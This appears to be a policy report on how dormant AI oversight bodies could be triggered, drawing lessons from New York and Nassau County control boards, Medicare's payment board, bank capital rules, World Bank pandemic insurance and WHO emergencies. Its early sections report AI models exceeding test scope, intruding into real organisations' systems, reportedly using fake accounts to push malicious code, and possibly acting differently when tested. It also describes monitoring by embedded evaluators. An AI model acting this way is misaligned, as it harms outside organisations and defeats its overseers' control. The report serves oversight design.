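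Small samples create a different kind of dispute. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

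Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. If a law had set the trigger at 20%, the model would have crossed it by a single run, and Anthropic could reasonably have demanded a retest. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this or better training explains why newer models behave better.

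A reassuring result is even harder to interpret. In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as low. It had raised the rating from "very low" in February because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. If it had missed such misalignment, the company thought its safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

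Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

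They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A rating from such methods should barely change officials' estimate of the danger. They also could not assume that METR would agree about the next model, because its main reason for agreeing would not hold for a more capable one. A dormant body that waited for a company's own assessment to show high risk might therefore wait too long.

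### Signs that AI is automating AI research

If AI systems took over most of the work of improving AI, dangerous abilities might appear faster than a dormant body could respond to them. Early evidence of such a change would be very valuable, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, is already disputed. In August the company judged that it had not reached the threshold but acknowledged that it was less confident of this, SiliconANGLE reported. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. If this threshold had been the trigger for an oversight body, the first dispute would have been over whether the body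 had any power to act.

A doubling in the pace of progress also takes time to detect. Suppose an index of AI ability normally rises by 15 points a year and each measurement could be wrong by 4 points. If the pace doubled, the index would be 3.75 points above its expected level after three months, which could be measurement error. After six months the gap would be 7.5 points and much harder to dismiss, but by then the developer would have made a year's normal progress.

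Asking researchers how much AI helps them is quicker but less reliable. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests.

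A company could instead measure how much of the work AI does. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list of concerns, which includes the claim that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. A legislature using such a figure would have to define "leading" a task. The company could also change the percentage by dividing the same work into more tasks.

#### Pretraining loss as an early signal

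Pretraining loss is a more objective measure. It shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to each piece of text that actually came next, so lower is better. If a model always gives the correct continuation a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69, using natural logarithms. Raising that probability to 60% lowers the loss to 0.51.

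In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

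A developer can calculate a model's loss before reinforcement learning begins, which makes loss an early signal. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it helps researchers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in response to OpenAI's.

A faster fall does not show what caused it, however. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests an explanation in which AI does little of the research. OpenAI, on this account, failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers continued to make discoveries. When it solved its technical problems in early 2026, it could apply all those discoveries at once and use much more compute. The resulting acceleration might be temporary, whereas automated research might sustain or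 even increase it.

A similar dispute concerns Anthropic's models, whose scores on a general capability index began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025. Many people credited AI coding agents. But *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models had a similar acceleration in 2024, before such agents were good enough to explain it. The speed-up at Anthropic might instead be the delayed effect of large-scale reinforcement learning.

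Measures of ability do not always move together. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR researchers hypothesised on 5 December that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. This might explain why the prediction loss of OpenAI's models departed from its earlier trend while two capability indices did not. Epoch AI had earlier compared four measures and found no acceleration in one, a set of machine-learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Officials could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which reasonable measure they choose.

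OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a voluntary trigger based partly on loss. As Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Lorica reports Anthropic's concerns that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

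Loss also depends on the text used, and a model can have a lower loss on computer code than on novels. A company that chose its own sample could pick one that made its progress look slower. An outside body would do better to keep its own secret sample and have the right to test every large model on it after pretraining. It could then compare companies directly, though it would still need other tests to detect the effects of reinforcement learning.

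### Incidents and near misses

An incident is firmer evidence than a test score, because the model has done something. Legislators can also define incidents without agreeing on how to measure ability. Mengesha points to nuclear safety, where the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard classification lets people in different countries interpret an event quickly. AI incidents are harder to classify. For example, if a model copied itself to an outside computer and did nothing more, experts might disagree about whether it was an emergency.

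California's reporting duty took effect on 1 January 2026, but the law does not require the first annual summary until 1 January 2027. The summary will combine the reports and remove identifying details, so readers may learn how many incidents occurred without being able to judge how serious each one was. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to implement the California law, that the state still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

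Companies' voluntary disclosures give a better idea of what a reporting system might miss. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

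Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models had done. The search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access, which Anthropic discovered only in August while collecting material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an initial scan to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

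The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. California's 15-day reporting limit would not have shortened that delay, because the 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident. A legislature that wanted faster warnings would also have to require regular searches for incidents.

The number of incidents a developer reports depends partly on how hard it looks. If one developer searches all its transcripts and reports four incidents, while another searches a thousandth of its own and reports none, the first may still have the safer models. A trigger based on the number of reports would penalize the more careful developer. Requiring every developer to disclose how many transcripts it searched, and how it chose them, would make the numbers easier to compare.

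People who agree on the facts of an incident may still disagree about what it means. According to the critic's list that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic wrote to Congress that its models' intrusions were best understood as the result of a configuration error rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that letter. A trigger that required proof of a model's goals would raise this dispute every time. A legislature could avoid it by making the trigger depend only on whether the model had entered a system without permission, and leaving the explanation to the investigation that followed.

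This simpler trigger would cause more false activations, since a badly configured test can make a fairly safe model look dangerous. But if the same error recurred, the body could suspend the test instead of the model.

### Realised harm

Deaths and financial losses are easy to define, and victims, hospitals and insurers can report them without the developer's cooperation. The public would also need little persuading that an oversight body should act after a disaster, but a body that waits for these harms starts work only after they have occurred.

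Suppose an AI agent begins stealing from online accounts without its operator's knowledge. It takes $1 million in the first week, and the amount it takes doubles each week after that. The total passes $100 million, the damage threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act, during the seventh week. If investigators need another four weeks to identify the model responsible, the total reaches about $2 billion.

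Many cases would be harder to trace than a theft. Mengesha's examples are a cyberattack that weakens safety procedures in a biology laboratory and psychological harm that builds up slowly among vulnerable users. The developer could blame the attacker or the laboratory in the first case, and could argue in the second that users had been unwell beforehand. A body that had to prove causation before it activated might spend months on a single case.

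A harm trigger is still worth having in case every earlier signal fails. It would be most useful for harms that begin small and continue, such as the thefts, because an order could still prevent most of the damage.

### Assessors inside the companies

The developer usually sees the early signals first, and outside testers have often received a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also does not reveal dangers that depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers all internal use.

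An embedded assessor works inside the company instead. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months examining models during training, testing and internal use, looking for attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

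Assessors with the right access could shorten activation lag. In the Model Suspension Panel example, the developer took 72 hours to report a breach it had already noticed. An assessor who learned of the breach when the staff did, and could call the panel at once, would reduce the lag from ten days to seven.

The current arrangements may not provide that access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot's access appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but also concludes that the access appears to fall well short of Altman's promise. Short projects also leave gaps. Transluce's staff would not be there after their six weeks to notice if the tests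 stopped working.

Companies also keep some control over what assessors publish. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays, though Apollo has secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apart from what METR noted in the text, redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

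Greater access can lead to more redactions. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which relied on one document, but removed nothing from it. METR saw far more internal data for a later study of how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

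That is a good reason to keep information from competitors, but a weaker reason to keep it from a public oversight body. A law could let companies redact an assessor's published report but require the assessor to send the body the full version. The body would then need strong security, since a leak could speed up the rival developers it was meant to oversee.

However, confidential access would not settle public disputes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify cleanly, and that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra wants assessors to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can check their judgement and notice if they have been too friendly to a company. If an oversight body activated on evidence that only it and the developer had seen,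 outsiders could not tell whether its order was justified.

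## Bodies and rules with numerical triggers: city finance, Medicare, banks and pandemic insurance

Numerical triggers work under better conditions in finance and health than they would for frontier AI. Accountants have agreed rules for measuring a budget deficit or a bank's capital, and doctors can count deaths, but nobody has an equivalent measure of danger from AI. Even so, triggers in finance and health have had problems. One county went to court over what counts as a deficit, most failing American banks reached their trigger too late for it to limit the losses, and Congress abolished a Medicare board that had never had a member.

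### New York City and Washington

In 1975 New York City was close to insolvency. The Manhattan Institute's *Taking Control* recounts that the state legislature created a control board that September, chaired by the governor and including the mayor and the city and state comptrollers. During a "control period" the board could reject the city's financial plans, contracts and borrowing. That period ended in the mid-1980s, but the board remained. According to the encyclopedia entry *New York State Financial Control Board*, the board must assess every year whether its powers should return.

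The *NYS Financial Emergency Act for the city of NY* lists the events that trigger a control period, beginning with a missed payment on the city's bonds or notes. The board "shall reimpose a control period" if it determines that any one of them has occurred, or that there is "a substantial likelihood and imminence of such occurrence". Members therefore have discretion in making this determination, but once they make it they must reimpose control. The likelihood clause lets them act before a default, when control can still do some good.

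This board needs no new appointments before it can act, because several of its members already hold public office. The drawback is that the mayor helps to judge the mayor's own budget. The act also preserves the board's power until certain bonds are repaid, under a pledge to the bondholders, which gives investors a reason to oppose repeal. Justia's *New York State Financial Emergency Act for the City of New York* (2025) still lists the act among the state's laws, about four decades after the board's main powers became dormant.

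Congress set up a similar authority for Washington in the *District of Columbia Financial Responsibility and Management Assistance Act of 1995*, but much less of it remains. The D.C. Council's *Control periods described* lists the events that start a control period, including a request by the mayor for advances from the US Treasury and a failure to put enough revenue into a debt reserve. After a control period ended, the authority still had to review budgets and warn Congress and the president if another became likely, according to the *Code of the District of Columbia*. Those duties stopped when it suspended its activities in 2001. The text of the law on FindLaw shows that members' terms expire on suspension, so the authority has no members while it is dormant.

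To revive the Authority, the chairs of the House and Senate appropriations committees must give notice that a control period has begun, and the president must then appoint new members, under a provision reproduced by LegalFix. Both steps delay activation. The listed events also count "as determined by the Authority", which has no members while it is dormant, so the committee chairs would presumably have to make the finding themselves. The District's Chief Financial Officer has duties in years without a control period, under arrangements that the D.C. Council approved in 2001, so at least one permanent official still monitors the accounts.

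### Nassau County's fight over a deficit

In 2000 Nassau County, a suburb of New York City, asked the state to create the Nassau County Interim Finance Authority, a board that could borrow on the county's behalf and monitor its budget. The board must impose a control period if the county runs a deficit of 1% or more in its main operating funds, or if such a deficit is substantially likely and imminent. The calculation must follow generally accepted accounting principles, the standard American rules. The county's 2011 budget was $2.7 billion, so the trigger was a deficit of $27 million. The court ruling in *Matter of County of Nassau v Nassau County Interim Fin. Auth* (Diamond, 2011) describes what happened when the board used this power.

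Much of the argument was about property tax refunds. The county planned to borrow $100 million to pay them in 2011 and to count the loan as revenue. The board said the accounting rules did not allow this, and in January 2011 it put the shortfall at $219 million. Counting the loan as revenue would have reduced the shortfall to about $119 million, and also accepting the county's late list of savings and asset sales would have reduced it to $49 million, still well above the trigger. The county's own comptroller and its legislature's budget office had found similar risks in the original budget. On 26 January the board took control, which let it freeze wages and reject contracts and borrowing.

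The county's best argument was that the board had tolerated the same practice before. In 2009 and 2010, after an opinion from the county's lawyers, the board had let the county count some of these loans as revenue and allowed deficits that might otherwise have triggered control. The Nassau County Comptroller said the board was applying the standard accounting rules to the budget for the first time since its creation. Judge Diamond questioned whether the board would have taken control under its earlier practice.

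In court, the county argued that the power had expired in 2008, along with an initial period of closer supervision. Diamond ruled that the power lasted as long as the board's bonds remained unpaid. The county's own documents for a bond sale in December 2010 had warned investors that the board could still impose a control period.

The county also objected to the board's use of "predictive judgment" only 26 days into the financial year. It read the law as requiring the board to wait until the deficit had occurred. Diamond answered that waiting would postpone the decision to February 2012 and defeat the purpose of the law, since "imminence" refers to a future event.

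Diamond thought the board's reversal looked reasonable. The gap was larger than in earlier years, reserves had fallen, and the board had criticised the borrowing in its published reports. But Diamond left the claim that the reversal was arbitrary for a later decision and ruled only that the county had not shown enough to block the takeover in the meantime.

The court had barred the board from acting between the hearing on 18 February and the ruling on 11 March. That three-week delay mattered little for an annual budget. If an AI system's harm doubled every week, it would grow eightfold over the same period.

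The final accounts did not settle who had been right either. Nassau County reported an unaudited deficit of $50.4 million for 2011, nearly twice the trigger, though on a different accounting basis. The county comptroller had argued in mid-2011 that the county would have been close to breaking even if the board had not changed its treatment of the loans. Both could be true, because without permission to borrow for the refunds, the county had to pay more of them out of current income, which raised the deficit. The takeover had therefore changed the deficit that was supposed to justify it, and a similar feedback makes market prices unreliable as triggers.

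Litigation continued long after the takeover. Three unions brought separate cases against the wage freezes of 2011, 2012 and 2013, again arguing that the power to impose them had expired in 2008, according to a decision published by the New York State Unified Court System. A federal judge upheld the 2011 freeze, sparing the county from returning roughly $101 million, as The Bond Buyer's *Federal Court Ruling Bolsters Nassau County Control Board* reported.

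Forecasts let the board act early, but they also let it stay in control for as long as it could predict a deficit. The board can end a control period when none of the conditions for starting one exists, and a forecast deficit is one of those conditions. In November 2023, almost 13 years after the takeover, the control period was still in force. The Nassau County Comptroller's *NIFA Does It Again* (2023) accused the board of using "wildly pessimistic and speculative projections" about later years to prolong it. The law's outer limit is 1 January 2030 or the date when the board's bonds are paid off, whichever is later.

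Buffalo's board has a looser trigger. Under the New York State Senate's *Control period*, the board may take control after listed events or whenever it determines that "a fiscal crisis is imminent". Such a trigger would have avoided the quarrel over the $100 million loan, but it would also have given a judge much less to check.

### The Medicare board that never met

The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, created an Independent Payment Advisory Board to slow spending on Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. Under the U.S. Code's *Independent Payment Advisory Board* (2011), Medicare's chief actuary decided whether the trigger had been reached. Each year from 2013, the actuary compared the projected five-year average growth in spending per person with a target. KFF's *FAQs* explains that the target followed general and medical inflation until 2019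 and would follow economic growth from 2020.

If projected growth exceeded the target, the board had to propose cuts the following January. The health secretary would carry them out automatically unless Congress intervened, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board*. Mondaq's *No IPAB Medicare Cuts Triggered for 2019 CMS Actuary Rules* notes that, with certain exceptions, Congress could stop the cuts only by passing a law that saved as much in another way. The cycle would take about two years, so an excess found in 2021 would lead to proposals in 2022 and cuts in 2023.

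The calculation worked as planned. Medicare spending grew slowly, and every year the actuary found it below the target. KFF reported that in 2017 Medicare's trustees expected spending to exceed the target for the first time in 2021. By June 2017 the board still had no nominees, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2017).

The board was empty, but Pink Sheet's *Medicare Spending Growth Won't Trigger IPAB Cost Reduction Plan* (2017) pointed to a warning that the health department could make the cuts if no board existed. With this fallback, a president could not disable the trigger by appointing nobody, so opponents had to repeal the law itself. Congress did so in February 2018, three years before the trustees expected the first activation.

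Abolishing a dormant body is easier than abolishing a working one. The Medicare board had no staff, no record of success and no members to defend it. Drug companies and others that Medicare pays could see what they stood to lose, while each taxpayer would have gained little from the savings. Opponents could tell from the actuary's forecasts how much time they had. Because the trigger had never operated, repealing it changed nothing that voters would notice.

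This history weakens the argument that people have little reason to oppose a dormant body if they expect it never to be activated. Mondaq called the mechanism "deeply unpopular" although it had never cut any spending; opponents cared about the threat. A panel that suspends dangerous AI models may attract more sympathy than one that reduces medical spending, but developers would have an advantage that Medicare's suppliers lacked. They would see their own test results first and could start lobbying for repeal before the public knew that a model was approaching the trigger.

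### Capital limits for American banks

A bank's capital is roughly the difference between what it owns and what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. In 1991, after hundreds of savings institutions had failed, Congress required supervisors to act when a bank's capital fell below fixed levels, a rule called prompt corrective action. The rule works like a dormant power, though it creates no new body, because supervisors who might prefer to wait must respond once capital is low enough.

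The limits below are those in force during the 2008 financial crisis. A risk-weighted ratio counts safer assets at less than their full value.

| Category | Total capital, risk-weighted | Core capital, risk-weighted | Core capital as a share of all assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
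| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |

A bank falls into a lower category if it fails any of the three tests. An undercapitalised bank must submit a plan to restore its capital. If its tangible equity, the most solid part of its capital, is 2% of assets or less, it is critically undercapitalised, and supervisors must generally close it within 90 days.

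The crisis was the first serious test of the rule. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied the results in *Bank Regulation* (2011). From 2006 to September 2010, 295 banks failed, and 270 of them (92%) had first fallen below the limits. All 270 still caused losses to the federal deposit insurance fund. Their median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that failed without first falling below the limits. After allowing for differences in the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference that could have been due to chance.

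The trigger came late because capital falls only when a bank records its losses. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets and $8 million in capital, or 8%. Borrowers stop paying, but for several months the bank does not write down their loans. When it records a loss of $6 million, it has $2 million in capital and $94 million in assets, or 2.1%. It has dropped from the best category in the table to the worst in one report. Similar drops happened often. Of the 270 banks, 40% first entered the process below the ordinary undercapitalised level, and nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for no more than two quarters.

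Supervisors had usually seen the trouble much earlier. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5% had appeared on a supervisor's watch list in the two years before they failed, a median of 631 days beforehand. But supervisors did not always use their discretion. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action outside the capital rule until the last 180 days before failure. That share fell to about 22% among later failures in the sample, so supervisors improved during the crisis.

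GAO had warned of this in 1991, when it found that a bank's capital usually fell only after other problems had appeared, and it repeated the warning in February 2007.

Other figures gave earlier signals. GAO built a statistical model that combined capital with earnings, unpaid loans, liquid assets and unstable funding. In early 2008, the model put the average risk of failure within a year at about 20% for banks that later failed without reaching the trigger, compared with about 3% for healthy banks. Under the activation rule set out earlier, a 20% risk justifies intervention if missing a failing bank does more than four times as much harm as intervening in a sound one. GAO recommended that supervisors consider additional triggers of this kind. Of the 29 experts it surveyed, 23 wanted to modify the banking rule, though they disagreed on how.

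The capital limits did have some value. Supervisors told GAO that the rule helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to wait, and served as a backstop when a bank contested another order. The 90-day limit gave potential buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which led to higher bids. Banks also tended to hold more capital than the rule required to avoid triggering it, which may be the most important benefit. A comparison of losses among failed banks does not show any of these benefits.

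### The World Bank's pandemic insurance

After the slow international response to Ebola in West Africa in 2014, the World Bank created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to send money quickly to the poorest countries during an outbreak. Investors and insurers provided up to $425 million in cover from July 2017. They would lose money if an outbreak satisfied conditions set in advance, and an outside firm, AIR Worldwide, would do the calculation. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives the conditions for a coronavirus, all of which had to hold:

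- The outbreak had reached 250 cases, and 250 people had died in countries eligible for World Bank lending.
- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the cases.
- At least two countries had 20 or more deaths each.
- The number of cases in eligible countries was growing exponentially.

The 12-week condition built a delay into the trigger. An outbreak that doubles every week grows about 4,000-fold in that time. The growth test added more delay, because AIR needed data for a given week and the one after it. COVID-19 first satisfied the test in the week beginning 31 March 2020, and AIR announced on 17 April that the outbreak had met all the conditions. Ten days later the facility's steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. All transfers were complete by 30 September, more than five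 months after the trigger.

The payout exceeded the $107.2 million that donors had paid in premiums, as Meenan notes in *The future of pandemic financing*. The World Bank adds that the poorest countries accounted for only 0.62% of known cases when the conditions were met. The money was therefore less late for them than the worldwide figures suggest, although poor countries also had fewer tests to find cases.

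The insurance paid nothing for the 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo because the policy covered only epidemics that spread across borders on a large scale. Only four people died outside the country, all in Uganda. In *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025) argue that critics blamed the trigger when the real cause was the choice of which events to cover. The distinction is fair, but it would have made no practical difference to a health ministry that needed the money.

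A separate cash fund, which the steering body could release at its discretion, did pay $50 million for that outbreak and $11.4 million for an earlier one in the same country. Madhav and colleagues consider this flexible fund one of the facility's successes. They are more critical of the growth test, which outsiders could not easily reproduce because the method and data were hard to obtain. They suspect that investors wanted the test to show that an epidemic was still getting worse and the money would still be needed. A growth test can also exclude a long, serious outbreak that spreads slowly.

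Madhav and colleagues think the prospect of a payout is more likely to make a country search harder for cases than to make it relax disease control as an outbreak nears the trigger, though the latter is possible in theory. A harder search would be good for public health but bad for the insurers, whose prices assumed weaker surveillance.

The bonds matured in July 2020, and the World Bank did not renew the insurance. *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back*, an opinion piece in Devex, objected to shelving the scheme during a pandemic. The whole facility closed on 30 April 2021.

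### Lessons for a frontier AI trigger

| Case | Lag | Gaming and disputes | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City board | Short, since the members already hold office | The mayor helps to judge the city's budget | Dormant for about four decades, with a pledge to bondholders |
| Washington authority | Notice from Congress, then new appointments | Nobody sits on it to make the finding | Suspended since 2001, still in the legal code |
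| Nassau County board | Four months from first warning to control, then a three-week court stay | Loans counted as revenue; years of lawsuits | Active from 2011 and still in control in 2023 |
| Medicare board | About two years from finding to cuts | Opponents attacked the law, not the figures | Repealed in 2018 without ever having a member |
| Bank capital rule | Often two quarters or less before failure | Banks can delay recording losses | Outlasted the crisis, with calls for earlier triggers |
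| Pandemic insurance | At least 12 weeks, then months of payments | Growth test that outsiders could not check | Closed in 2021, after one payout |

Nassau County and its board worked from the same budget, but the treatment of one loan changed the calculated deficit by almost four times the trigger. A measure such as Mehta's compute-based risk score would be easier to dispute, because no accounting standard exists for a model's autonomy or reach. A law could at least specify who calculates the figure and from which records, and require every result to be published while the body is dormant. The Nassau board's published warnings helped it in court, but its earlier leniency hurt its case. An AI body that overlooked a bad test result one year should likewise expect a developer's lawyers to cite that leniency the next.

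Bank supervisors also had a long list of failures to study, which AI officials lack. GAO could examine which figures had distinguished 295 failed banks from thousands of sound ones. There have been only a few serious AI incidents, most of them unlike one another, so nobody can tune a numerical trigger this way. Madhav and colleagues warn against the obvious substitute of designing the trigger around the most recent event. They recommend testing it against a wide range of invented scenarios, including some that should not activate it.

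The way conditions combine matters as much as the threshold set for each. New York's boards can act on any one event, whereas the pandemic insurance required every condition to be met at once. If six independent conditions each have a 90% chance of being met by a given date, the chance that all six are met is 53%. An AI trigger that required a large training run, a high test score, an incident and proof of harm would protect developers well, but it would rarely operate in time.

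A fixed numerical trigger can back up officials' power to act earlier on their own judgement, even if the trigger is reached late. Capital limits did this for bank supervisors, and the pandemic facility's two funds complemented each other in a similar way. Relying on judgement alone is risky, as bank supervisors knew about most of the failing banks and often waited to act. An AI law could give officials discretion but require a suspension after one specified event, such as a confirmed escape.

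Under the pandemic insurance, a country that found more cases came closer to a payout, but an AI developer that finds more incidents risks a suspension, so it lacks the same incentive to report. The developer is more like South Africa, which, according to Madhav and colleagues, suffered for being the first to report the omicron variant of COVID-19. Besides requiring developers to search for incidents, an AI oversight body might promise milder orders to those that report early.

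The contrast between New York's board and Medicare's suggests that a dormant body is more likely to survive if somebody outside the government has a stake in it. Bondholders lent money partly because of the control board's powers. Insurers of AI developers might likewise offer cheaper cover while a credible oversight body existed, which would give them a reason to resist its repeal. That is untested, and a simpler precaution is to appoint the members on the body's first day. Washington's arrangement would suit AI poorly, because a president would have to find qualified people, and they would have to learn the work, while the AI model they were meant to stop was still running.

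## Bodies activated by judgement: health emergencies, sanctions and cyber reviews

Nassau County and its control board argued about accounting because their trigger was a number. A judgement trigger can cover dangers that nobody knows how to measure, but in the cases below people disputed what the evidence meant, who had the right to decide, and whether the body still existed.

### The WHO's emergency committees

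The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, allow the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) to declare a public health emergency of international concern. The regulations define this as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The definition sets no minimum number of cases or deaths.

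Before deciding whether to declare an emergency, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) must consult the affected country and seek advice from an emergency committee of outside experts, chosen for each outbreak from a standing roster. The committee's advice is not binding. In July 2022, nine members of the mpox committee opposed a declaration and six supported one, but Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency anyway.

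A declaration gives the WHO very little power. The agency can recommend measures on matters such as travel and screening, but governments may ignore them, and the recommendations lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them. The declaration is therefore mainly a warning, and its value depends on how governments respond.

#### Ebola in 2014

The WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014. Director-General Margaret Chan convened an emergency committee on 6 August and declared an emergency on 8 August, 138 days after the announcement. By then the affected countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths.

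The committee took two days and was unanimous. Almost all the delay came before the director-general, who alone can convene a committee, asked for its opinion. Internal emails that journalists obtained in 2015 showed senior WHO officials worrying that a declaration would anger the affected countries and damage their economies. Critics had also accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger of the 2009 influenza pandemic, which was milder than many had feared. An independent panel that reviewed the Ebola response in 2015 called the delay unjustifiable.

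The claim that the declaration came late is therefore well founded in this case, but the effect of an earlier one is harder to estimate. About 94% of the eventual 28,600 cases came after 8 August, so there was still much harm to prevent. Large-scale foreign help began in September, when the United States announced a military mission and the UN created an emergency mission. If an earlier declaration had brought the same help eight weeks sooner, and cases were doubling every four weeks, the outbreak would have been a quarter of the size when help arrived.

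But governments might not have responded to a declaration in June as they did in September. By September the outbreak had reached several capital cities and infected American aid workers, and those events may have moved governments more than the WHO did.

#### COVID-19 in January 2020

The WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020, by which time China had confirmed 557 cases, and disagreed over whether the outbreak was an emergency. Several members thought it was too early to declare one, and objected that the regulations provided no intermediate level of alert. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency, and the committee agreed to meet again in about ten days, or sooner if necessary.

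The committee met on 30 January. By then China had confirmed 7,711 cases, partly because it was testing more people. Another 18 countries had reported 83 cases, and the virus had spread between people in three of them. The committee now favoured a declaration, and Tedros made one the same day.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the international response in 2021, thought the outbreak had probably met the definition by the first meeting. On that view, the declaration was about a week late. The panel was much more critical of what followed, and called February 2020 a lost month. Many governments waited until the WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March, 41 days after the declaration, although the word "pandemic" had no legal effect under the regulations.

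An extra week of warning would probably have changed little in countries that did not use the 41 days they had. Other governments acted without waiting for the WHO, including Taiwan, which began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December. The declaration was neither necessary nor sufficient for a quick response, so its timing, the usual complaint, explains only a small part of what went wrong. Wilkinson and colleagues also treat COVID-19 as a cautionary case, because the global response was disjointed even though the WHO existed.

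An AI oversight body whose only power was to declare an emergency would have the same weakness. Governments and developers would need to decide beforehand what each would do after a declaration, as in Mengesha's proposed registry of response plans.

#### The rules in force since 2025

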